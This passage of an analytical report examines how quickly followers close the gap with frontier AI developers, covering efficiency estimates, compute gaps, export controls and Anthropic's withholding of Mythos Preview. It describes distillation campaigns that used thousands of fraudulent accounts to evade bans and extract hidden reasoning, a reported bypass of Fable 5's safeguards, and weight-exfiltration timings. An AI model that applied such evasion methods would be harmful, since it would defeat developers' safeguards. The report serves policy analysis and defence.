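The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. In pre-training, the long first stage, a model learns from a huge amount of text. Developers then teach it to follow instructions and to reason, which is called post-training. The 2024 study leaves out post-training, which has improved a great deal since.

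MIRI also measured a slightly different rate, which it calls catch-up. This is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls once a model has reached it. Unlike a pioneer, a follower knows that the goal is achievable, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs (distillation). For this reason, Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate, while MIRI kept them. The catch-up rate is the right one for calculating a lag, since a follower only has to repeat what somebody has already done, but it already includes some of the help that followers get from distillation.

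These figures are imprecise. For each of a dozen score levels on the Artificial Analysis index, MIRI's post picks out the models that reached the level with less compute than any before them, and fits a line through them. The estimated yearly reduction in the compute needed ranges from a factor of 2 to about 30,000, with a median of 16 and a weighted average of 57. A single unusual model can skew a fitted line. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, a difference that cannot reflect a week's progress in algorithms. Still, leaving out Grok 3 and another high-compute model only lowers the average to 44, and the median stays at 16.

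The lower estimates have problems too. Ho and colleagues' main method depends on how quickly performance grows with compute, which they estimated from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. The 2024 study assumes that all companies have equally good software at any one time. Ho now calls that assumption clearly false and accepts that it could bias the result a lot in either direction. The best guess for catch-up seems to be between 10 and 20, but 3 and 60 are both possible.

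### From a compute gap to a lag in months

These rates imply a lag for any given gap in compute. Suppose a leader trains a model with compute C, and a follower has only C/G. If better algorithms make each unit of compute E times as useful every year, the follower's compute is worth (C/G) × Eᵗ after *t* years. The follower matches the leader's original model when this equals C, so

lag in years = ln G ÷ ln E.

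| Yearly gain, E | Lag with a tenth of the leader's compute | Same, if the follower's compute also grows fourfold a year | Compute gap that would give a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 11 months | 1.4-fold |
| 6 | 15 months | 9 months | 1.8-fold |
| 16 | 10 months | 7 months | 2.5-fold |
| 60 | 7 months | 5 months | 3.9-fold |

With a tenth of the leader's compute, a follower could catch up in four months only if efficiency rose 1,000-fold a year. Catching up in six months would still require a 100-fold rise each year. Better algorithms alone therefore cannot explain the measured lags if the compute gap is tenfold.

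Growth in the follower's own compute, included in the third column, helps to narrow the difference. According to Pilz and colleagues, the compute used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010, or roughly quadrupled each year. If a follower's compute grows at the same pace, the lag becomes ln G ÷ ln(4E). At a 16-fold yearly gain, the lag is seven months, close to the six that Epoch AI measured for general ability under its stricter rule.

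The gap in training compute may also be smaller than the gap in budgets. The formula compares the compute in two final training runs, but a company's budget also covers experiments, failed attempts and serving customers. A follower can skip many of the leader's dead ends, so it can put a larger share of its money into the final run. Suppose the leader has $1 billion for research and training and puts 20 percent of it into the final run, while the follower has $100 million and puts in 80 percent. Their budgets differ tenfold, but their final runs cost $200 million and $80 million, a 2.5-fold gap. At a 16-fold yearly gain, that gives a lag of four months. Companies seldom publish the real figures, so it is hard to say how much of the short lag this explains.

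Secrecy, by contrast, lengthens the lag by however many months the follower takes to learn of each improvement. The whole measured lag is only about four to six months, so either leaders don't keep their most important methods secret for long, or followers have found ways to do without them, such as distillation.

Outspending a rival lengthens the lead slowly, because the rival's lag grows with the logarithm of the leader's compute advantage. Each doubling of that advantage adds between seven and eight months if efficiency triples every year, but only three months if efficiency rises 16-fold a year.

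### Whether small developers get the same gains

The calculation so far assumes that a better algorithm helps a small training run as much as a large one. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) question this in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They call an improvement compute-independent if it saves a similar share of compute at any scale, and compute-dependent if it helps large runs a lot but helps small runs little or even harms them.

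Sanderson and colleagues' main example of a compute-dependent improvement is the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models. A transformer can process all the words of a passage at once, which makes good use of many chips but adds overhead that outweighs the benefit in small models. They estimate that it cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 20 to 50. By contrast, a better way of encoding the position of each word in a text helps models of every size.

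They then trained small language models of two sizes with and without several such improvements. Together, the compute-independent improvements had the same effect as using up to 3.5 times as much compute. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and left the larger ones about level with the baseline. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restricting hardware would slow progress without stopping it. The results fit their distinction, but neither model size was large enough for the compute-dependent improvements to give a clear benefit. The same team adds in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, so a small developer may have trouble discovering the next one.

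Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found signs that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. The 2024 study implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, but in small training runs, all the improvements they tested or found in the literature came to less than 100-fold. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 6-fold to 26-fold as compute increased 30-fold, according to Epoch AI's review.

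Extending that trend to the large models of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this comes from two changes whose effect depends on compute: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If this is right, developers with large budgets got most of the benefit.

The 2024 study looked for such an effect in data on past models and judged it negligible. The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues is more direct because they ran experiments, but they had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their finding and offers another possible explanation. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models. In that case, developers short of compute might find methods suited to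 smaller runs if they looked for them. Better training data may also explain much of the recent progress. Epoch AI points out in its review that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

The dispute probably matters more for individuals than for companies. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute still trains models large enough to benefit from transformers, so its lag may be only slightly longer than the formula gives. A university group with a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute would wait four years even if efficiency rose tenfold a year and the group got the full gain, and much longer if it got only part of it.

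### Capabilities with and without a ceiling

Smaller developers' lag behind the leaders can stay the same length but matter less over time. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and a more accurate one is now of little use. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Once the leaders are close to it, further gains hardly help them, and smaller developers catch up.

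*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, works out when falling training costs erode a leader's advantage. It compares a follower with a fixed budget, who benefits only from better chips and algorithms, with a leader who also spends more every year. If a measure of performance has an upper limit, both developers approach it and the gap between them shrinks to nothing, even though the leader's compute grows much faster. If the measure has no limit, the gap generally persists and may keep growing. The exception is a measure that rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

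The same skill can have a ceiling on one measure and none on another. Suppose a task is a series of steps, and one mistake fails the whole task. Over some years, the leader's error rate per step falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, and the follower's falls from 2 percent to 0.1 percent.

| | Leader at first | Follower at first | Leader later | Follower later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing a 10-step task | 90% | 82% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
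| Length of task completed half the time | 69 steps | 34 steps | 6,931 steps | 693 steps |

Although the follower has almost caught up with the leader on the ten-step task, the gap between the longest tasks they can complete has grown from 35 steps to more than 6,000.

The right measure depends on the harm. Someone who wants help with a known procedure gains little from a model better than the task requires. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that this may be true of reproducing a software flaw, automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through key steps towards a weapon. Such capabilities eventually reach developers with small budgets, and limits on chips only delay that. But there is no obvious ceiling on how many targets an attacker can hit, or on how well an attacker can adapt to a defender who is also improving.

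The advantage of a stronger model depends on the opponent. In chess, a cheap phone can now beat any human champion, so a stronger program adds nothing against a human, though it would still help against another program. Similarly, a criminal with an old open-weight model may do well against a hospital that never updates its software, but badly against a bank that defends itself with the newest model.

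Fogelson and colleagues are describing the long run. They warn that even where performance has a ceiling, the gap first widens and then narrows, and the narrowing may take a long time. In their set-up, the leader's compute also grows faster than the follower's, so the follower takes longer and longer to reach each level the leader has reached, even while their scores converge.

### The cost of running many copies

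Anyone who has a model's weights still has to pay to run it. Attacking AISI's simulated network with GLM-5.2 cost $46 a run. If attacking a real network cost the same, ten attempts on one hospital would cost $460, which almost any criminal could afford. Ten attempts on each of 5,000 hospitals would cost $2.3 million.

That barrier also falls with time. MIRI's post cites research finding that the price of a given level of test performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. At the slower of those rates, the attack on 5,000 hospitals would cost $460,000 after one year and $92,000 after two.

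The post argues that running costs matter little for catastrophic misuse. It cites a paper in which language models developed working software attacks for about $24 each, and concludes that a model's ability to do a task matters more than the cost. A commenter replied that costs do matter for tasks at the edge of what models can do. The post's argument seems right for a harm that takes a single success, because even a very expensive run might cost less than the laboratory equipment a biological attacker would need. The argument is weaker for harms that require many successes.

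Higher running costs also offset some of the savings in training. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. According to research that Gundlach and colleagues cite, this improves performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but it makes each answer considerably more expensive. MIRI's post compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen series, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one took roughly a tenth of the training compute and performed better, but cost more to use because it wrote much more text per answer. A follower that saves money on training this way has less left over for running many copies.

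Large companies can run more copies of an AI model because they own more chips. Falling prices don't reduce this advantage, because they make each copy cheaper for everyone. Pilz and colleagues expect the advantage to last even after the companies' models stop being better than everyone else's.

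## Whether rivals can catch up with less computing power

Most developers of leading open-weight models have far fewer chips than the companies they are chasing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.AI) combined. OpenAI spent even more. The open-weight developers' models trail by only months, so these developers must be getting more out of each chip or getting help from the leaders.

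A follower could invent better methods than the leader, copy the leader's methods, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Epoch AI asks whether each of these helps the follower more than the leader, because a method that doubles what everyone gets from a chip leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. That is the right test of who will lead. But misuse depends more on how soon a follower reaches a level the leader has already passed, and even a gain that both sides share helps the follower get there sooner.

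### Inventing better methods

Researchers who are short of chips have a strong reason to use them efficiently. DeepSeek, for example, developed a method called MLA that cuts the memory a model needs while it writes an answer. Another of its methods, GRPO, reduces the computing power needed for training by trial and error. The model answers each question several times and learns from how the answers compare, so the developer doesn't need a second large model to judge them. A small company can also risk trying an untested idea more easily than a leader whose training runs cost many times as much.

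Epoch AI still thinks the leaders probably innovate faster. AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, so the leaders, who have more compute, can test more ideas. They can also outbid others for staff. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what their counterparts at DeepSeek earn after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, reasoning models, and the scaling laws that predict how performance rises with compute. DeepSeek published its MLA and GRPO techniques, so the leaders could use them too.

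### Copying the leader's methods

A follower can learn a leader's methods from researchers who change jobs or gossip with friends at other companies, or can piece them together from public hints. After Google DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 program could predict the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not the details. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that it took about half as much compute.

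DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case among language models. OpenAI presented the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It guesses that o1 took ten times as many, assuming that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and spent relatively little on the later training.

The $5.6 million training cost in DeepSeek's report on V3, the model R1 was built on, covers only the final training run. Many people took it to mean that R1 had cost almost nothing, but it leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, calls the figure misleading for another reason, that it omits the cost of data DeepSeek allegedly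 took from American models. The $5.6 million is a reasonable guide to the cost of repeating the run with the recipe and the data in hand, but a new competitor would have to spend far more.

Epoch AI doubts, for several reasons, that copying makes up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving their own models in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if copying could replace research. The leaders copy as well, and open-weight developers make that easy by publishing their work. Copying may still explain why followers reproduce a breakthrough such as reasoning within months.

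### Training on the leader's outputs

Distillation is the only one of the three methods that clearly favours the follower, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. The follower sends many questions to the stronger model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can learn the intermediate steps too. The follower can also ask the teacher to grade the student's attempts and train the student to earn higher grades.

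DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, using about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI estimates that these total about 4 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
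| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion weights in total, so even the largest student is much smaller than its teacher. The smallest student scores 86 percent as high as R1 on MATH but only 36 percent as high on AIME, which is harder. A small model can therefore learn a narrow skill well and still do poorly on the harder problems within it.

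These scores show how much worse smaller students perform, but not how much compute distillation saves. Epoch AI estimates that the students needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach the same score on GPQA, and orders of magnitude less on MATH. It doubts the MATH figure because savings that vary so much between two tests probably don't apply to general ability.

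The evidence on broader ability is thin. Olmo 3, an open model built using distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation can account for only part of that saving. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini appears to be several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people who compared their answers preferred the larger model only about 56 percent of the time. The small models do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but not a tenfold one.

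A saving of that size could explain much of the short lag. Ho and colleagues, after trying to exclude distilled models, estimated that algorithms improved sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 15 months behind. If distillation cut the effective compute gap from tenfold to between twofold and threefold, the lag would fall to between five and seven months. The measured lag is about six months, but both inputs are too rough for the match to be strong evidence.

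A student model also can't learn from answers its teacher model refuses to give, which may explain Kimi K3's weak hacking scores. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited by Epoch AI, says a model usually needs large-scale practice of its own to reason well across many kinds of task. A follower therefore still has to build practice tasks and buy the compute to run them.

### The accusations of February 2026

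On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies got it through resellers.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills sought, according to Anthropic | Rough amount of text |
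|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics | 1.5 billion tokens |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision | 34 billion tokens |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | 130 billion tokens |

The last column assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Lambert suggested. On that assumption, MiniMax collected over 30 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thinks that around 100 billion tokens could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. DeepSeek collected much less, under half the size of its own R1 data set. That probably couldn't explain much of its models' general ability, but it may still have been useful for a particular purpose, such as grading.

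The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, so a typical one may not have looked unusual. Anthropic says it noticed the pattern across accounts, when hundreds of them together sent tens of thousands of similar requests aimed at the same narrow skill. It identified the companies from technical data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen the same users on their own services. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic detected it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

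Other American companies made similar complaints that month. TechInformed reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its work, and that Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) describes the accusations as part of a long dispute over where fraud ends and standard practice begins.

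Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that Chinese officials called distillation a standard method when US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment.

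Distillation isn't illegal, and American companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The complaint is that the Chinese companies broke the terms of service and disguised who they were. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, acknowledges that outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found researchers and companies describing how they trained domestic models on American ones. This is independent evidence of the general practice, but it doesn't establish who ran the accounts Anthropic banned.

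### Later campaigns and the response

The reported volumes grew. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day, according to a news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. At that peak rate, MiniMax's whole campaign would have taken less than five days.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The size of the campaigns makes heavy use of distillation plausible, but some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out long after R1, so at best the list could apply to later versions. The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and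 Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, so that data can have affected only the last few weeks of training. SCSP cautions that test scores can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

Anthropic later said that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. If that is right, a developer can make distillation much harder without closing its model to everyone. But IBTimes UK relays claims by unnamed sources that the Chinese companies turned to OpenAI, whose defences were weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first active in early July, that tried to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. OpenAI linked the core of the operation to people connected with Moonshot.

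According to the same unnamed sources, Moonshot then relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that was only 64 days behind at its release. Nobody has published technical evidence for this claim. If it is true, one developer's safeguards do little to lengthen the lag as long as a rival sells access to an equally good model to train on. The American companies have begun to share information about suspicious accounts, and the three agencies recommend giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers.

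### Stealing the weights

Copying stolen weights and setting up servers might take days or weeks, so a thief's lag would be close to zero. Everyone else's lag would stay the same unless the thief published the weights. A state that wanted an advantage over other countries would have good reason to keep them secret, and published estimates of the lag wouldn't reveal the theft.

A stolen model is also more useful for training another model than one behind a paid service. Whoever has the stolen copy can ask it unlimited questions without being banned, and can see the probability it assigns to every possible next word. A new model learns more from those probabilities than from the finished answers.

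A cap on outgoing data delays a thief longer when the file is larger. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer it in 13 minutes. At a limit of one megabyte per second, the theft would take 11 or 12 days, giving staff a chance to notice. The limit has to leave room for the model's ordinary answers, which are small by comparison. Developers can also encrypt the stored weights, so that a stolen disk is useless without the key, and require several people to approve any copy. These measures would not reliably stop an intruder who controlled the software that enforces them, or several employees working together.

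No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but this is only weak evidence of good security, since a careful thief would go unnoticed. The distillation campaigns are slightly better evidence, because companies that already had the weights of the best American models would have little reason to send those models millions of questions through fraudulent accounts. A Chinese intelligence agency could still have a copy of the weights that it doesn't share with those companies.

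### Chips that Chinese companies can buy

Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips, argues that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are. People see Chinese models improve and conclude that the controls have failed, when some of the improvement came from distilling American models. Large-scale distillation also takes advanced chips, so the controls limit it too.

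The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a chip now two generations behind the company's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions set in January 2026. Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff.

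Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. A US commerce official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China's government was now the main obstacle, because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. The first deliveries came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each approved company had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

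Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November, its interim chief executive said that it had stopped shipping them but didn't explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Reuters had found that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. At $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion pays for only 80,000, so either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of the waiting chips as sold or Reuters' estimate of 600,000 is too high.

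If the number is roughly right, China's own government kept more computing power out of the mainland that autumn than many AI companies have. It presumably accepts a shortage now to build a stronger chip industry later. According to James, Chinese chips already lead the domestic market, but they could do so even if total supply were small, because the government keeps most foreign chips out.

### Rented and smuggled chips

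A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting them in another country. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the US government had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the customer receives no hardware or software. In mid-November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) released a rule to close this gap.

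The new rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will give a company headquartered in China, or another restricted country, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also covers chips already in place, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule counts linked data centres together and treats a data centre's refusal to give information about its customers as a warning sign.

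Each of these chips can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Running at 30 percent of that speed, 750 of them could train a model like R1 in about seven months. Going by Epoch AI's guess about o1, training that model would take them more than five years. The limit therefore rules out frontier training at a single site but still allows a company to distil a model, improve an existing one or run many copies. A company could also rent chips below the limit at each of several unlinked data centres, which would be awkward for training one large model but fine for running copies.

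The rule may be difficult to enforce. WilmerHale points out that BIS earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Data-centre owners may therefore well challenge the rule in court. If the rule survives, it could affect a lot of hardware. The investment bank Jefferies expects it to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the same chips.

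Smuggling is harder to measure. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the export controls cover. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American companies in those countries are exempt if they report every month.

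A smuggled shipment of 750 H200s would cost about $22 million and could support a company that relies on efficient methods and distillation. Matching the leaders would take far more chips, since Epoch AI expects their new data centres to contain millions each. Smugglers would struggle to hide that many.

### Whether the compute gap will widen

Epoch AI tentatively believed in April 2026 that the overall gap in compute between American and Chinese companies had not changed much, which would explain why the gap in ability had also stayed fairly steady. It thought the compute gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because American companies were building enormous data centres while export controls and a weaker chip industry held Chinese companies back. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

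The gap in test scores has followed no steady trend. According to SCSP's reading of Epoch's general index, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points when R1 appeared in January 2025 and 9 points that November. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

The end of licensed sales and the new limit on renting both came after Epoch AI's forecast, and both make a wider compute gap more likely in the next year or two. After that, much depends on how fast China can expand its own chip production. Epoch AI also mentions that the leaders could use their best models to speed up their own research and move further ahead even if the compute gap stayed the same.

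Even doubling the leader's advantage in computing power would probably lengthen the lag by months, not years. Distillation could offset part of that increase as long as the leaders sell access to their best models. Limits on Chinese companies also don't prevent an American company from publishing a capable model. Amazon, which has no shortage of chips, has already released the weights of Ergo.

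## Whether withholding a finished model lengthens the lead

Amazon chose to publish Ergo, but a developer can also withhold a finished model from the public. Anthropic did that with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in June the US government briefly forced the company to shut down two newer models. Rivals could keep training their own models in the meantime. Withholding can still give defenders a head start if they can use the model before attackers have one as good.

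### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic attributes this skill to the model's general ability to write code and carry out long tasks, which every other leading AI company is trying to improve.

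Anthropic withheld the model from release but gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called the programme Project Glasswing. Members could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to stage attacks on their own systems to find weak points. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Many partners had already had the model for several weeks, so their head start began before the announcement.

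Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that the company was holding the model back until it had enough compute to serve more customers. A developer that withholds a model because it is short of chips will release it when the chips arrive, whether or not defenders are ready.

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including more from the power, water and healthcare sectors (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It forecast that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

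A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing members. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic therefore kept a model of this class from the public for nine weeks, then withheld only its most dangerous functions.

### How soon rivals arrived

OpenAI needed between one and three months to catch up with Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (7 May 2026) cites a source familiar with GPT-5.5-Cyber who considered it roughly on par with Mythos, although Mythos was narrowly ahead on one major test. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had beaten Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome, according to SC Media.

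Open-weight developers were slower to catch up with Mythos Preview. In October, GPT-6 Astra had passed Mythos Preview on Mantell and Stewart's hacking index, but the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was still slightly behind Mythos Preview. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, but its high general scores are weak evidence about its hacking skills because Kimi K3 did poorly on ExploitBench.

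By early December, when the period in Anthropic's forecast began, at least one rival had clearly reached the level of Mythos Preview, but that rival also restricted who could use those skills. The more worrying part of the forecast, a release without safeguards, had not clearly come true, though GLM-5.3 came close.

### How exclusive the capability was

Some researchers doubted that Anthropic was withholding much. The security company AISLE gave smaller models the relevant pieces of the code in which Mythos Preview had found its showcased flaws. The Decoder reports that all eight models noticed one of the best-known flaws, in the FreeBSD operating system, including a small open-weight model that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Results on other flaws were uneven. In a separate study by Vidoc Security, Claude Opus 4.6 found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system in all three runs, while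 GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

AISLE's task was much easier than the original, because the researchers had already picked out the right piece of code. AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, later also cautioned that when the models were given the repaired FreeBSD code, only one reliably recognised it as safe, and three reported a flaw in every run.

False alarms matter a great deal in a real search. Suppose a program has 10,000 pieces of code and ten of them contain a serious flaw. A model that spots all ten but also flags a third of the sound pieces gives engineers 3,330 false alarms to check. If it wrongly flags only one sound piece in a thousand, they have about ten. Fort thinks that software around the model can separate the real flaws from the false alarms, and that many cheap models searching everywhere will find more flaws than one excellent model that has to guess where to look. That could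 work well for a company with good checking tools, but less well for a volunteer who maintains open-source software alone.

An attacker also has to turn the flaw into a working attack. Drew Dennison, chief technology officer of the security company Semgrep, had tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 at finding one common type of flaw, and it slightly outperformed Claude models. But he told SC Media that Mythos stood out for producing working attacks at scale, not for finding flaws, and that no open-weight model was close to that in July. The same skill reduces false alarms, since a working attack proves that the flaw is real.

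Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) largely supports Dennison on attacks and AISLE on detection. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well a model can build an attack. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Earlier comparisons had rated the two models equal, partly because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older tests.

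The improvement in finding flaws was harder to measure. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 3.6 times as many serious flaws as their 2025 average, but spending on the search had probably risen sharply too, with Anthropic paying for much of it. Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly gave fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious.

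If Epoch AI is right, Anthropic mostly withheld the skill that would have helped attackers most, and defenders outside Glasswing could do much of the searching for flaws with public models. For example, the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning product, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws.

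### The export-control order of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government took over Anthropic's decision about who could use it. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who found a way round some of its safeguards. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including those on its own staff, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. News Times (2026) reports that the letter containing the order threatened criminal and civil penalties.

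Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that one narrow bypass doesn't justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, since probably no company can make a model that resists every bypass.

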